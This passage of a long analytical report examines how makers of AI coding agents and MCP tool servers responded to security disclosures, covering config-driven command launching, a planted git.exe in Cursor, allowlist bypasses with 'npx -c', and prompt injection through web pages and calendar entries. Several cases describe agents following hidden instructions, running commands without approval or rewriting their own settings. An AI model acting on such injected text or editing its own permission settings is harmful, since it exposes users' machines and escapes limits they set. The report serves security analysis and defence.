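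The directory limit still matters to a user who lets the file tools run without approval but approves every terminal command and settings change. For that user, the limit keeps the file tools away from saved credentials, so a symlink that escapes it weakens security.

Other makers treated comparable failures as vulnerabilities. The reference filesystem server's maintainers fixed a symlink escape in their server three months before VulDB published the one in Desktop Commander. Glama's *SHELL COMMAND AUDIT 2025 11 04* (2025) describes another project in which shell commands could reach files outside the permitted directories. That project rated the flaw's severity at about 7.5 and began checking the paths in every command, whereas Desktop Commander's maintainers had documented the same behaviour as a known limitation. The failures in each pair were technically similar, but the makers responded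 differently because they disagreed about what their directory limits were for.

The maintainers eventually fixed the absolute-path bypass in version 0.2.33, according to Desktop Commander's *Release Notes*. They also fixed a related bypass that used command substitution, a shell feature that inserts the output of one command into another. The file tools now refuse to follow symlinks out of the permitted directories, and the maintainers added tests for this. They listed all of these changes under "Security" and thanked two contributors, but did not explain why they had reconsidered.

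The maintainers could make these changes and still consistently call the restrictions guardrails, because an agent that can write and run its own programs can do what a blocked command does without using it.

The CVE records reflect the disagreement less accurately than the issue tracker does. Neither record has the disputed tag, although each quotes a maintainer who questions whether the problem matters. The symlink record is instead marked as affecting a product its maintainer no longer supports, which is hard to reconcile with the maintainers' reply or the releases that followed. A third record from the same day, OSV's *CVE-2025-11491* (2025), covers another injection flaw in the server's command handling and includes no statement from the maintainers.

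### How often do maintainers refuse?

The Desktop Commander case only partly supports Chi's claim that maintainers routinely close injection reports as "wontfix". The maintainers at first declined to act, but they said they would leave both issues open in case users complained, and they later fixed both bypasses. Chi also says maintainers reply that the STDIO transport is local and works by design, but Desktop Commander's maintainers based their argument on how people use the product and what its restrictions were meant to do.

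The policies of OpenClaw and mcp-server-for-powershell show that some maintainers are prepared to refuse such reports in advance, but not how many reports they have received or closed. Not all maintainers take this position. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server*, which covers a tool server for a product that stores passwords and other secrets, lists prompt injection as a threat that can lead to code execution. But it excludes vulnerabilities inherent in the underlying model. A report that a model followed instructions in a stranger's text could plausibly fall under either provision, so HashiCorp could argue for accepting or rejecting it.

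He et al. give the most systematic count of accepted cases. They searched CVE records from January 2025 to February 2026 for "MCP" or "Model Context Protocol" and found 119. Removing duplicates and reserved or rejected entries left 108. They excluded 72 because "MCP" meant something else, such as a type of chip packaging, and another 8 because the record was not about a specific MCP component. They dropped 4 more as incomplete or unconfirmed, leaving 24.

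Of these 24 vulnerabilities, 7 are command injection, 5 are path traversal (access to files outside a permitted location) and 4 are other forms of remote code execution. Eleven are in tool servers, 8 in client applications and 5 in software development kits. He and colleagues attribute 18 of the 24 to insufficient input validation. They conclude that most are familiar software flaws, and that those in tool servers can be exploited without a language model.

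That conclusion fits `kubectl_scale` and mcp-server-git well, but the choice of records favours it. The dataset leaves out CVE-2025-66404 and CVE-2025-63603, the two records against tools that run whatever they receive, and all three Desktop Commander records. "Insufficient input validation" explains those five records least well. He and colleagues also say that their filtering retained every known high-severity case from public advisories, but CVE-2025-53355, which scored 7.5, is missing. They have since extended the dataset beyond these 24 records, so later versions may fill some of the gaps.

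Like the count of disputed CVE records, this dataset cannot measure how often maintainers refuse reports. The Desktop Commander bypasses entered the public list because crem reported them to VulDB. If crem had stopped at the project's issue tracker, the maintainers' first answer would not appear in the data.

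## Is MCP's launching of any configured command a flaw?

A client has to start a local tool server before a model can call the server's tools, and it does so by running a command from its configuration. In April 2026 the application security company OX Security argued that this step is a vulnerability in MCP itself, because the client runs whatever command the configuration contains. Anthropic answered that the behaviour is expected.

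### The command runs first

A configuration entry for a local server can be as short as this:

```json
{ "command": "python", "args": ["myapp.py"] }
```

The client passes both values to an MCP software development kit (SDK), the library that handles the protocol. The SDK starts `python myapp.py` as a process, and the client sends it an opening message. If the process replies properly, the client can use it as a tool server. Otherwise, the client reports an error.

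Suppose someone changes the entry:

```json
{ "command": "echo", "args": ["hello"] }
```

The SDK starts `echo`, which prints one word and exits. The client reports an error because it got no proper reply, but the command has already run. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* objects to this order. CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026) explains that nothing checks beforehand whether a command is meant to start a tool server.

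A client would have trouble checking that a configured command starts an MCP server. It can't tell from `python myapp.py` whether the script implements the protocol, and the only general way to find out is to run it. The client could instead compare the command with a list prepared in advance. A match would show that somebody had approved the command, which is probably more useful to know than whether it starts an MCP server.

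The dangerous value in this dispute is in the configuration, and the client acts on it before any tool server is running. In the disputes over individual tool servers, the model wrote the value into a tool call to a running server. OX Security calls the problem command injection, but the attacker doesn't need a semicolon to add a command, because the `command` field exists to hold one. The SDK resembles `run_command` in that respect, and the dispute is about who can fill in the field.

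On a laptop, the user normally controls the configured command and gains nothing by abusing it. Penligent, a security vendor, supports the maintainers' position, saying that local developer tools have started subprocesses for decades and that the design is "not inherently wrong". Cantina, another vendor, says the failure occurs when a client accepts untrusted input, uses it to shape the configuration, and then starts a process with the developer's privileges.

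### How outsiders get to the configuration

The research began with GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers were reviewing possible attacks on AI software when they found a flaw in a feature for configuring a custom STDIO server. They then looked for the same pattern elsewhere.

They reported it to LangFlow, an open-source AI framework owned by IBM, on 11 January 2026. By their account, they tried repeatedly to reach the maintainers and got a direct acknowledgement only on 18 March. OX Security published its findings on 15 April. Its announcement, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, also describes repeated requests to Anthropic to fix the root cause. The company gives no dates for these, but says it told Anthropic that it planned to publish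 and Anthropic did not object.

The announcement sorts the attacks into four families. So does the accompanying OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory*, but the two lists have different fourth families, which makes five routes in all:

| Route to the configuration | Examples | Who supplies the command |
|---|---|---|
| A settings page that accepts any command | LangFlow, LiteLLM, GPT Researcher | A visitor or account holder, depending on the product |
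| A settings page or task definition with a weak allowlist | Flowise, Upsonic | Someone who can add a server or task |
| A configuration file that the agent can edit | Windsurf | The author of web content the agent reads |
| A request for an option that the settings page hides | DocsGPT, Letta AI | Someone who can send the application a configuration request |
| A public catalogue of tool servers | Nine of the 11 catalogues OX Security tried | The publisher of a server |

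LangFlow is the clearest case of an outsider gaining access. Its developers designed it for local use, but OX Security used Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, to find more than 915 copies on the public internet. LangFlow gave a session token to anyone who requested one. A visitor could use the token to add a server with a command of their choice, so a stranger with no account could take over the machine. As with Ray, the design was tolerable on one developer's computer but dangerous on machines that anyone could reach.

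Other products required a login, which gives little protection if anyone can create an account. OX Security found that Bisheng, a platform for building AI applications, had open registration, so an attacker could sign up and then submit the command as a registered user.

Accepting STDIO connections while leaving them off the settings page, as Letta AI and DocsGPT did, is difficult to defend as intended behaviour. Letta AI, a platform for agents with long-term memory, offered its users only remote connections to tool servers. Its backend still accepted the STDIO type, so the researchers altered an outgoing request and ran a command on the company's production servers. DocsGPT had the same flaw. According to OX Security, both makers have patched their hosted services.

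In Windsurf, a code editor with a built-in agent, the outsider attacks through the model. The victim visits a malicious site and copies a prompt that looks legitimate. When Windsurf later fetches the site, it receives different content with hidden instructions, and the agent changes its own MCP configuration. The editor then starts the new "server" without asking. OX Security calls this a zero-click attack, but that overstates it, because the victim must first copy and use the prompt. In its announcement, OX Security also lists Cursor, a competing editor, as zero-click in the summary, but names Windsurf in the Q&A as the only editor that needed no user interaction.

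The catalogues raise a separate problem, because a malicious publisher can list a real tool server that contains hostile code. If a user chooses to install it, the client can launch exactly the command the user intended and still run that code. Checking whether a command starts a tool server would not catch this.

### What the figures count

OX Security says the affected supply chain has more than 150 million downloads and 7,000 publicly accessible servers, with up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. Its announcement does not explain how it arrived at these numbers. The company's summary sheet, *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover*, gives 50 million downloads under a headline of 150 million. It also lists more than 200,000 exposed servers, whereas the announcement gives up to 200,000 vulnerable instances.

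Downloads would be a poor measure of exposure even if it were clear how the figure was derived. One developer or automated build can download a package many times. A program that includes an MCP SDK is open to this attack only if an outsider can influence the command, which an outsider cannot do this way if the developer has written the command into the program's own code. The figure of 7,000 public servers is more useful to a defender, though a public server does not necessarily accept commands from strangers.

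The test results are firmer. OX Security ran commands on six production platforms and made more than 30 disclosures. These findings show that competent teams repeatedly made the mistake, but not how common it is among all programs that use MCP, because the researchers searched for products with the pattern.

Smimite, a developer who used the advisory to audit his company's tool server, thinks the headline suggests a broader finding than OX Security made. He reads the advisory as documenting command execution through untrusted launch parameters in MCP clients. That is serious, but a user whose client reads a private configuration file has a much smaller problem than "complete takeover" implies.

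### Anthropic's answer

According to OX Security, Anthropic declined to change the protocol's architecture, called the STDIO model a secure default and said developers were responsible for sanitising what they pass to it. That description makes some sense compared with a server that listens on a network, since an STDIO server takes messages only from the client that started it. But this restriction doesn't protect an application that lets strangers choose which process to start.

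The reply places responsibility on whoever knows where the command came from. LiteLLM's developers know whether a value arrived in a web request, but the SDK receives a string with no record of its source. LangChain and FastMCP, whose libraries pass configurations to Anthropic's code, made the same argument, according to CSO Online. OX Security answers that the SDK doesn't warn developers when they connect user input to the command field, and that one change to the SDK would protect every project that depends on it.

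According to SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks*, Anthropic's only apparent action after the report was to quietly update its security guidance to recommend using MCP adapters "with caution". SecurityWeek considers it fair to hold developers responsible for what they build, but takes the number of successful attacks as proof that they are not meeting that responsibility.

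The advice "with caution" is too vague. Developers need to know that anyone who controls the command field can run programs on the machine. OX Security gives better guidance on this point, recommending that developers treat outside configuration as untrusted and either block it or let it select only from commands set up in advance.

The MCP project has since explained its position more fully in its security policy. As of July 2026, the policy says that client and server may run with equivalent privileges and that the SDK does not defend either against the other. A malicious server already runs code because the client started it, and a malicious client already controls the process it started. The policy describes attacks between the two as one of the most common entries on its list of intentional behaviours. If the only harm is that one can crash or stall the other, the maintainers want an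 ordinary bug report.

The policy also states that the STDIO transport "is not a sandbox". Operators who run tool servers with reduced privileges must enforce that isolation themselves. A report is still in scope if it involves a sandbox escape or if someone can reach the affected SDK code through one of MCP's remote transports.

That reasoning covers a hostile client and a hostile server, but OX Security's attacker is usually neither. In LangFlow, the client isn't malicious, and the attacker fills in a form that sets which command it starts. The maintainers could extend their argument by saying that the SDK runs the commands that the application passes to it, and that the application gave the attacker access. OX Security could cite the exception for remote transports, since its attacks arrive over a network, but the exception doesn't fit very well because they arrive through LangFlow's own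 web interface and not through an MCP transport.

The MCP project still treats the matter as open. Its Security Interest Group, which sorts security topics and passes them to the right maintainers, covers process isolation for STDIO and ways for clients to verify the programs they start. The NSA warned in May 2026 that developers cannot patch MCP's risks one endpoint at a time and need to rework the whole lifecycle, beginning with the protocol's design. This supports OX Security's preference for design changes, but the agency was discussing implicit trust, shared context and tools that agents call at runtime, and it did not take a side on process launching.

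### What the CVE records cover

OX Security's work led to a group of CVE identifiers, which some later accounts treat as identifiers for MCP itself. MITRE's *CVE-2026-30623* (2026), published on 15 July, causes most of the confusion. It covers the feature for adding MCP servers in LiteLLM, a gateway through which applications reach models from different providers. The description names LiteLLM 1.18.10 and does not mention Anthropic's SDK.

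LiteLLM's makers may have started the confusion over which CVEs apply to MCP itself. In the company's notice, *Security Update*, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) described the CVE in their title as command injection "via Anthropic's MCP SDK". llmist's *MCP Security*, the documentation for an agent toolkit, goes further and attributes the same CVE to the MCP SDKs themselves. PolicyLayer's *Anthropic MCP STDIO RCE* labels the design issue CVE-2025-49596, but OX Security lists that number as an earlier flaw in MCP Inspector, a tool for testing servers.

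Accounts also differ on whether the LiteLLM attacker had to log in. Dholakia and Jaffer say the attacker needed a valid LiteLLM key, and OX Security agrees. SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-30623* says no login was needed, and the US agency CISA gave the flaw a severity score of 9.8, assuming that an attacker needs no privileges. Both errors may have arisen because MITRE's description leaves out the login requirement. The flaw passes the access test either way, because a key for sending requests to a language model does not normally entitle its holder to run programs on the gateway.

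LiteLLM has a second vulnerability record that overlaps with the first. OSV's *CVE-2026-42271* concerns two endpoints that let people test a tool server before saving it. Anyone with a valid key could use them, whatever their role. Dholakia and Jaffer list the same endpoints under CVE-2026-30623. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026) shows that CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities on 8 June. More than five weeks later, CISA's assessment of CVE-2026-30623 still recorded no exploitation. Anyone who looked up only the identifier in LiteLLM's announcement would have missed how urgent the update was.

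The other disputed products have their own identifiers, with the details below as OX Security gives them:

| Product | Identifier | Who gains | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | The author of a web page that the victim opens | No fix listed |
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | A person with a valid key | Fixed |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | The author of content that the agent reads | No fix listed |
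| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | A person who can add a tool server | No status listed |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | A person who can define a task | Added a warning |

Like the Ray flaw that Anyscale accepted, GPT Researcher's flaw lets a malicious web page make a program on the visitor's computer start a command.

Flowise and Upsonic had both seen the danger. They restricted the command field to a few launchers, including `npx`, which runs JavaScript packages. Flowise also stripped special characters. But `npx` has an option, `-c`, that runs any command given to it, so this entry passes a check on the first field:

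```json
{ "command": "npx", "args": ["-c", "echo hello"] }
```

This is the same argument problem as in `run_git`. The maker restricted which programs the application could run, but one of the permitted programs could start any other. These two identifiers are easy to justify whatever one thinks of MCP, because each product had its own limit, which failed.

That bypass is relevant to LiteLLM's fix, which checks the command's name against a new allowlist. The list contains `npx`, `uvx`, `python`, `python3`, `node`, `docker` and `deno`, and operators can add more. The check blocks `echo` in the command field, but several of the permitted programs will run code supplied in their arguments. The change to permissions is probably more important. Dholakia and Jaffer say that an attacker now needs the administrator role to reach this code, and an administrator is much less of an outsider than an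 ordinary key holder.

A table in OX Security's announcement lists ten products with identifiers, marking three as patched, one as carrying a warning and six as only reported. This does not match SecurityWeek's statement that makers patched more than ten high and critical vulnerabilities. The table also gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same identifier, but the advisory assigns Jaaz CVE-2026-30616.

### The makers who declined

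In the advisory, OX Security names 13 products or projects whose makers it says treated its findings as expected behaviour. They are Anthropic's MCP SDK and its coding agent Claude Code, LangChain's MCP adapter, FastMCP, browser-use, an Amazon project for running tool servers, Nvidia's agent toolkit, and Google's Gemini CLI and Firebase Studio. The other four are GitHub Copilot, Cursor, OpenHands and PromptFoo. Chi's complaint did not give these names, but they come only from OX Security, whose reports the makers turned down.

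OX Security groups the makers' replies under three reasons but doesn't say which maker gave which. Some said their product exists to let users run code. That is a reasonable answer if the person who writes the configuration is the person whose machine runs it, but a poor one for a shared server where one customer's command can reach another customer's data.

Others said that their code is only a transport layer and that developers who use it must secure their own applications. Anthropic makes the same argument, which is most convincing for a library with no end users of its own. It doesn't work for a company that ships a finished application, because there is no other developer to secure it.

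The remaining makers relied on a sandbox. OX Security accepts that isolation can keep an attacker away from other users' data, but says the attacker could still mine cryptocurrency, route traffic through the service or use its computing power for free. Whether this counts as a gain depends on the service. If it already gives every customer a container for running code, the attacker gets nothing new, and the maker can limit excessive use with quotas. If customers were supposed to get only a chat window, running programs is new access even inside a container.

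OX Security says that every editor and coding assistant it tested except Windsurf requires at least one user action before the configuration changes, and that the makers of those tools therefore don't count the attack as a vulnerability. But the user may approve the edit without knowing what it contains.

### Would a safer default keep the function?

One argument for the current design is that an SDK has to launch many kinds of tool servers. They come as Python scripts, JavaScript packages, containers and compiled programs, and developers write new ones all the time. Allowing only a fixed list of programs would defeat much of the purpose of an open protocol.

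OX Security replies that it never asked for the launcher to be removed. Its researchers suggested that developers define the permitted commands in advance and let user input choose among them. Alternatively, they suggested a setting, `allow_unsafe_command_execution=True`, that a developer would have to turn on before the SDK accepted arbitrary commands. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post sharply critical of Anthropic, lists a wider set of requests, including running only what a manifest declares and making catalogues require security manifests signed by verified developers. SecurityWeek also lists sandboxing at the protocol level.

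These changes would have quite different effects:

| Change | What it would stop | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| A list of complete commands, arguments included | An outsider's own command in a settings page | Malicious code inside an approved program |
| An allowlist of launchers | `echo` in the command field | `echo` in the arguments of a permitted launcher |
| A setting that unlocks arbitrary commands | Developers exposing the launcher by accident | Products whose developers switch it on |
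| A sandbox around the new process | Access to files and secrets outside it | Unwanted use of computing power |

An allowlist of complete commands is the strongest control and the most restrictive. It suits a hosted service, where the operator can choose the tool servers, but not a desktop client, where the user may want to connect a script they just wrote. That user has already decided to run the script when they add it to their private configuration file.

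A list of launchers is easier to adopt but gives less protection, as Flowise and Upsonic found. CSO Online reports that OX Security wanted the SDKs to block `sh`, `bash`, `powershell`, `curl`, `rm` and other high-risk programs by default. The article calls this an allowlist, but it is a denylist, and `python` can do everything the listed programs do. Blocking `python` as well would break the most ordinary configuration in OX Security's examples.

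The MCP client llmist is the best evidence for OX Security's claim that a safer default would preserve functionality, because it already works in roughly this way. It starts commands from an allowlist and requires the developer to write `trust: true` for anything else, so custom programs can still run. Its documentation calls the allowlist necessary but insufficient, and warns that it does not sandbox the process. The client also rejects spaces and shell characters in the command string, which the documentation presents as a defence against the `npx -c` trick. In the Flowise bypass, however, `-c` was in the separate list of arguments, so that check would not block it.

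An opt-in setting would not have protected every product. LangFlow and LiteLLM both offered custom STDIO servers as a feature, so their developers might have turned the setting on. But they would have had to type the word "unsafe" next to a value that came from a web form, and a reviewer might have asked why. Letta AI and DocsGPT would probably have benefited more, since neither offered STDIO on its settings page and an SDK that refused arbitrary commands by default could have blocked the ones their backends accepted. The disruption to existing users would be modest, since programs that launch unlisted servers would stop working only until their developers added one argument.

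This shows that Anthropic could have chosen a safer interface, but that does not make the present one a vulnerability, because a feature can be improved without having been defective.

### One identifier or many?

Under CNA rule 4.2.14, the choice between separate identifiers and a single one depends on whether developers can use the SDK's process launcher securely.

There seems to be a secure way to use MCP's launcher. A developer can write `python` and `myapp.py` into the application's own code, which OX Security presents as the intended use. A hosted service can let its customers choose from prepared commands, as OX Security recommends, and that advice would make no sense if every use of the launcher were unsafe. On this reading, the separate identifiers for LiteLLM, GPT Researcher and the others are correct, and the rule gives no basis for replacing them with a single one.

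To get a single identifier, OX Security would have to argue that a use counts as secure only if ordinary developers can be expected to find it. There is respectable evidence for that argument, since dozens of disclosures followed the same pattern and two teams, Flowise and Upsonic, tried to prevent the attack and failed. But the rule depends on whether a secure way exists, however few people use it. Flowise and Upsonic failed because they let outsiders write the arguments to a powerful launcher, and allowing only complete commands from a list would have stopped the attack.

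Windsurf is a different kind of test for the first answer, because its configuration file was private and the outsider reached it through the model. Competing editors ask the user to approve such a change, so the launcher can be used securely if approval is enough. A CNA that doubts whether people read these approval requests could conclude that any editor that lets its agent change the file is using the launcher insecurely. Even then, it could assign CVE identifiers to the editors and not to the SDK.

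OX Security's better argument is based on the rule on insecure defaults. What the launcher accepts evidently surprised many developers, and Anthropic advised caution only after the report. An identifier issued on this ground would be in addition to the downstream ones, because LiteLLM would still need its role check and Windsurf its prompt. The argument's weak point is that the SDK has no default command. The developer has to supply one, and OX Security is calling the absence of a filter an unsafe default.

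GitHub, as the CNA for the MCP project, could reasonably accept or reject a report framed that way. OX Security's advisory lists the SDK among the rejected disclosures, without an identifier. A security team can therefore find entries for LiteLLM and Windsurf, but not for an untested product with the same mistake. A single identifier for the SDK would cover such untested products, but it would also flag every program that uses the SDK to start one fixed, harmless server.

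## Who answers for input the user chose to trust?

Several of the makers that rejected OX Security's reports ship finished coding agents, so they have no other developer to hold responsible. They can instead blame the user, conceding that a stranger wrote the harmful input but arguing that the user let it in by opening the repository, installing the extension or connecting the account.

Cursor, which makes the code editor of the same name, gave this reply in July 2026 to a report from the AI security company Mindgard.

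### A program called git.exe

A code editor runs git in the background to get information about the open project. According to Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* (2026), Cursor looked for git in several places on Windows, including the project's own folder. If that folder contained a program named `git.exe`, Cursor ran it with the user's permissions and kept running it at intervals while the project stayed open. Mindgard demonstrated this with a renamed copy of Windows Calculator, and calculator windows piled up.

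The attack only required a developer to download a stranger's repository and open it in Cursor on Windows. The developer didn't have to ask the agent for anything or approve a command. The attack doesn't involve the model, so it isn't prompt injection, but it is relevant because Cursor responded with a policy that also covers prompts, external content and MCP servers.

The report passes the access test easily, since a stranger who could only publish files ends up running a program on the developer's computer. Getting an answer from Cursor took much longer:

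| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Mindgard finds the flaw and emails Cursor's security address |
| 18 December | Mindgard asks Cursor to confirm receipt |
| 13 January 2026 | Mindgard asks on LinkedIn for a contact at Cursor |
| 15 January | Cursor's security chief blames a failed automation and invites Mindgard to the private programme on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform; Mindgard resubmits |
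| 16 January | HackerOne closes the report as informative and out of scope, then reopens it after Mindgard objects and the flaw proves reproducible |
| 20 January | HackerOne confirms that Cursor has the report |
| 16 February to 1 April | Mindgard asks four times for news, once directly to the security chief, and Cursor does not reply |
| 1 June | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it intends to publish |
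| 14 July | Mindgard publishes the details |
| 15 July | Cursor responds on its forum |
| August | Cursor announces a fix |

Mindgard published without showing that the flaw was still in Cursor in July. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, told The Hacker News (2026) that the last version the company had tested was 3.2.16, which it checked on 30 April. Cursor had since reached version 3.11. However, Cursor did not deny in its first statement that the flaw was still there.

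### Cursor's shared responsibility model

Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026) describes a "shared responsibility model" in which customers decide which repositories, prompts, external content, MCP servers, rules and tools to bring in, and Cursor gives them controls for managing that trust. Cursor's bug bounty generally excludes reports that depend on malicious input already being there. Excluding such reports from the bounty is a narrower position than claiming that no vulnerability exists. Cursor also admitted that it had not replied to Mindgard promptly.

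Cursor called the risk limited because the attack needs Windows and a file named exactly `git.exe` in the top folder. The Windows requirement does protect many developers, but the file name requirement protects no one because the attacker chooses the name.

Cursor offered a control called Workspace Trust, which opens unfamiliar folders in a restricted mode. Cursor's *Agent Security* says the feature is off by default and that restricted mode breaks the AI features. It advises people to open untrusted repositories in a basic text editor. That is sound advice, but it means customers can control what Cursor trusts only by giving up what they use it for. Mindgard did not test whether Workspace Trust would have stopped the planted program. The Hacker News points out that this depends on whether Cursor looked for git before or after checking if the user trusted the folder.

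Cursor's public position changed several times. It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* quotes a spokesperson who told the news site Dark Reading that the company was "addressing this". Cursor's forum statement of 15 July did not mention a fix. A customer, NIEREIN, then wrote in the forum post *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* that, according to press reports, Cursor said it addressed the issue on 13 July, a day before Mindgard published. NIEREIN's security team had paused use of Cursor and could find no official confirmation of a fix. The team's test suggested that a recent build no longer ran the planted file, even with Workspace Trust off.

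In August, Cursor updated its statement to say that the editor now finds git by a verified full path and rejects any copy in the open folder. It told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. A staff reply in Cursor's *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry* confirmed that the change was to the editor's behaviour itself and was separate from Workspace Trust.

The fix took almost nothing away from users, because hardly anyone needs an editor to run a copy of git that arrived inside a project. With `run_command`, however, the danger can't be removed without removing the tool. The argument that users are responsible is more persuasive when the maker can't fix the problem without taking away something users want.

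The finding also got a CVE identifier, though not from Cursor. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) appeared on 17 July as CVE-2026-63093, with a severity score of 8.7. It classifies the flaw as an untrusted search path, meaning a program looks for another program in a place an attacker can write to. As of 28 July, the record had no disputed tag. It listed only version 3.2.16 as affected and gave no fixed version, so NIEREIN's team could not have answered its question from the record.

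### The same file in other agents

Cymulate, the security company that had reported the symlink flaw in the reference filesystem server, published similar findings about other coding agents in June 2026. The Hacker News describes four different answers:

- **OpenAI** closed the report about its Codex desktop app as not applicable, on the grounds that someone who can replace `git.exe` already has access to the system.
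- **Cursor** closed a report about its command-line agent after eight days, saying that findings which need a malicious program "lack an attack vector".
- **Google** agreed that the finding about Gemini CLI, its command-line agent, was valid, but had released no patch by 4 June.
- **GitHub** accepted the report about Copilot CLI, later lowered the severity to low, and had not released a fix by then either.

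Chen's airtight hatchway argument, which OpenAI gives as its answer, doesn't fit the attack Cymulate describes. The attacker leaves the computer's copy of git in place, puts another file with the same name in a repository, and waits for a developer to download it.

A precedent from before coding agents is a 2020 flaw in Git Credential Manager Core, a program that stores passwords for git. The program would run a malicious `git.exe` from the top-level directory of a repository. The flaw was assigned CVE-2020-26233 and fixed, even though the victim had to download the repository first.

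### "Cloning is an act of trust"

GitHub makes the fullest case for the toolmakers in a post about its bug bounty programme. It says many reports are technically accurate but put the security boundary in the wrong place. In GitHub's view, if an attack needs the victim to seek out and engage with a stranger's content, the boundary is the victim's decision to trust that content. Its examples include downloading a malicious repository ("Cloning is an act of trust"), opening a crafted file and asking an AI tool to analyse untrusted code.

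A company can hardly accept responsibility for every harmful file, because it would have to inspect everything its users might open, including private files and material from other sites. GitHub scans for malicious content, but it hosts more than 600 million repositories and cannot vouch for them all. Anthropic similarly limits its responsibility for MCP tool servers. It reviews them against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but says in the Claude Code documentation that it does not audit their security.

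GitHub will still consider reports of ways to bypass an actual security control that affect users who have not actively trusted malicious content. But it is hard to say what counts as trusting it. People often ask an AI tool to analyse code because they have not yet decided whether to trust it. If the request counts as trust, a developer who wants a suspicious repository checked has already accepted the risk they were trying to assess.

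Researchers also reply that makers advertise the same activity they call the user's mistake. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* describes a second dispute with Cursor, in which Manifold Security made this argument. Cursor's command-line agent can work in a fresh copy of a project to avoid touching the developer's own files. When the agent made the copy, it ran a setup command from the repository before asking whether the user trusted the folder. It ran the command outside the sandbox even if the user had turned the sandbox on.

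Manifold reported this on 20 July 2026, and three days later Cursor released a build that ran the command only after the user accepted the trust prompt. Cursor then closed the report as informative and published no advisory. It said that the user has to download or open an attacker's repository, and that Manifold had not shown a way around Workspace Trust. Manifold answered that downloading repositories is what the product is for. It added that the year before, Cursor had accepted CVE-2025-64109, which had the same precondition and let a file in a repository start an attacker's tool server.

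Cursor's second reason may hold if it meant only the editor feature called Workspace Trust. It is still hard to reconcile with the fix, which moved the command behind a trust prompt. There would have been little reason for that change if running the command earlier did not matter. Manifold reported on 10 August that the command still ran outside the sandbox in current builds. The user's acceptance of the folder doesn't justify this, because a user who chose the sandbox had asked for protection even from a project they trusted.

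### A calendar entry that runs code

With desktop assistants, the argument applies to connected accounts as well as repositories. Claude Desktop, Anthropic's assistant for personal computers, accepts extensions, which are tool servers packaged for easy installation. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* describes a test with two extensions, one that read the user's Google Calendar and another, Desktop Commander, that could run commands.

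The researchers created a calendar entry containing instructions to download some code and run its build script. They then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it for me". Claude fetched the entry, treated the instructions as part of the task and used the command tool to carry them out. According to LayerX, no confirmation prompt appeared. The company gave the problem the maximum severity score of 10.

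LayerX calls this a zero-click attack, which is true in the sense that the victim never opens the calendar entry. But the victim must have installed a tool that runs commands, connected a calendar, and given Claude a request vague enough to cover whatever the calendar contains. LayerX says the flaw affects more than 10,000 users and 50 extensions. It doesn't say how many of those users had connected both a calendar and a command tool, so the number at risk from this attack could be much smaller.

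LayerX reports that Anthropic decided not to fix the problem "at this time", but doesn't give Anthropic's reason. Its own explanation is that makers resist fixes that would limit what a model can do unaided. The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* also presents the case as a conflict between security and usefulness. CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) says that Anthropic did not dispute the facts, and that the argument was over whether vendors must ship secure products or customers must configure them.

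The defect is hard to attribute to either extension, because the calendar extension returned an entry and Desktop Commander ran a command, as each promised. LayerX blames Claude's freedom to carry data from a low-risk source to a high-risk tool, and says the user should have to consent to that at least once. David C and Thacker worry about this combination of source and tool. Here, Anthropic's application decided how to combine the extensions the user had chosen.

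Saying that the user trusted the calendar also uses "trusted" too loosely. People connect a calendar to keep track of their own appointments, but other people can send them invitations. A user can trust Google to deliver those invitations without agreeing to do whatever the senders write in them.

### OpenClaw's written line

The maintainers of OpenClaw, the assistant that runs commands without approval by default, have tried to settle such arguments in advance. Under their security policy, they accept a report of prompt injection only if one of the program's safeguards also failed.

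Another version of OpenClaw's policy omits that condition and simply leaves "Prompt injection attacks" out of scope. Read literally, it would exclude an attack that begins with a stranger's text and ends with an escape from the sandbox, even though the version with the condition would accept it.

The policy treats plugins similarly, following the access test. A plugin the user has installed is allowed to read files and run commands, so a researcher has to show more than a trusted plugin doing something harmful. Under the same test, the maintainers also exclude reports in which the attacker must already be able to write to OpenClaw's own settings or memory files.

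When OpenClaw does limit what the model can do, its maintainers treat a failure of that limit as serious. In May 2026 they published an advisory about a guard meant to control which saved settings the model could change. The guard had allowed changes it should have blocked, and the fix made it refuse everything it did not expressly allow. OpenClaw (2026) rated the problem high severity, even though only the owner could reach the affected function, because the model "is not a trusted principal" and the guard was the explicit boundary between the model and the operator.

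The policy and the advisory are consistent. OpenClaw has a bug if a stranger can persuade the model to change what the operator allows, but not if the stranger can only persuade it to run a command the operator has already allowed. The user may suffer just as much harm in either case, but only the first involves the failure of a limit that was in place.

### When makers accepted the report

Amp, another coding agent, had the same problem in 2025. Outside text could lead the agent to rewrite its own settings, which its makers fixed. If a program's settings decide which actions need a person's approval, an agent that can edit them can approve its own commands. This broke the promise that the user would set the agent's limits.

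Anthropic has also fixed several flaws in Claude Code that involved a malicious repository, which might seem to fit GitHub's description of a user who chose to trust the wrong code. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it starts work there. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (2026) lists three flaws in how the program handled settings that came with a project:

| Identifier | What a repository could do | Promise that failed | Fixed in |
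|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59536 | Start a tool server before the trust dialog appeared | Nothing from the project runs until the user accepts the folder | 1.0.111 |
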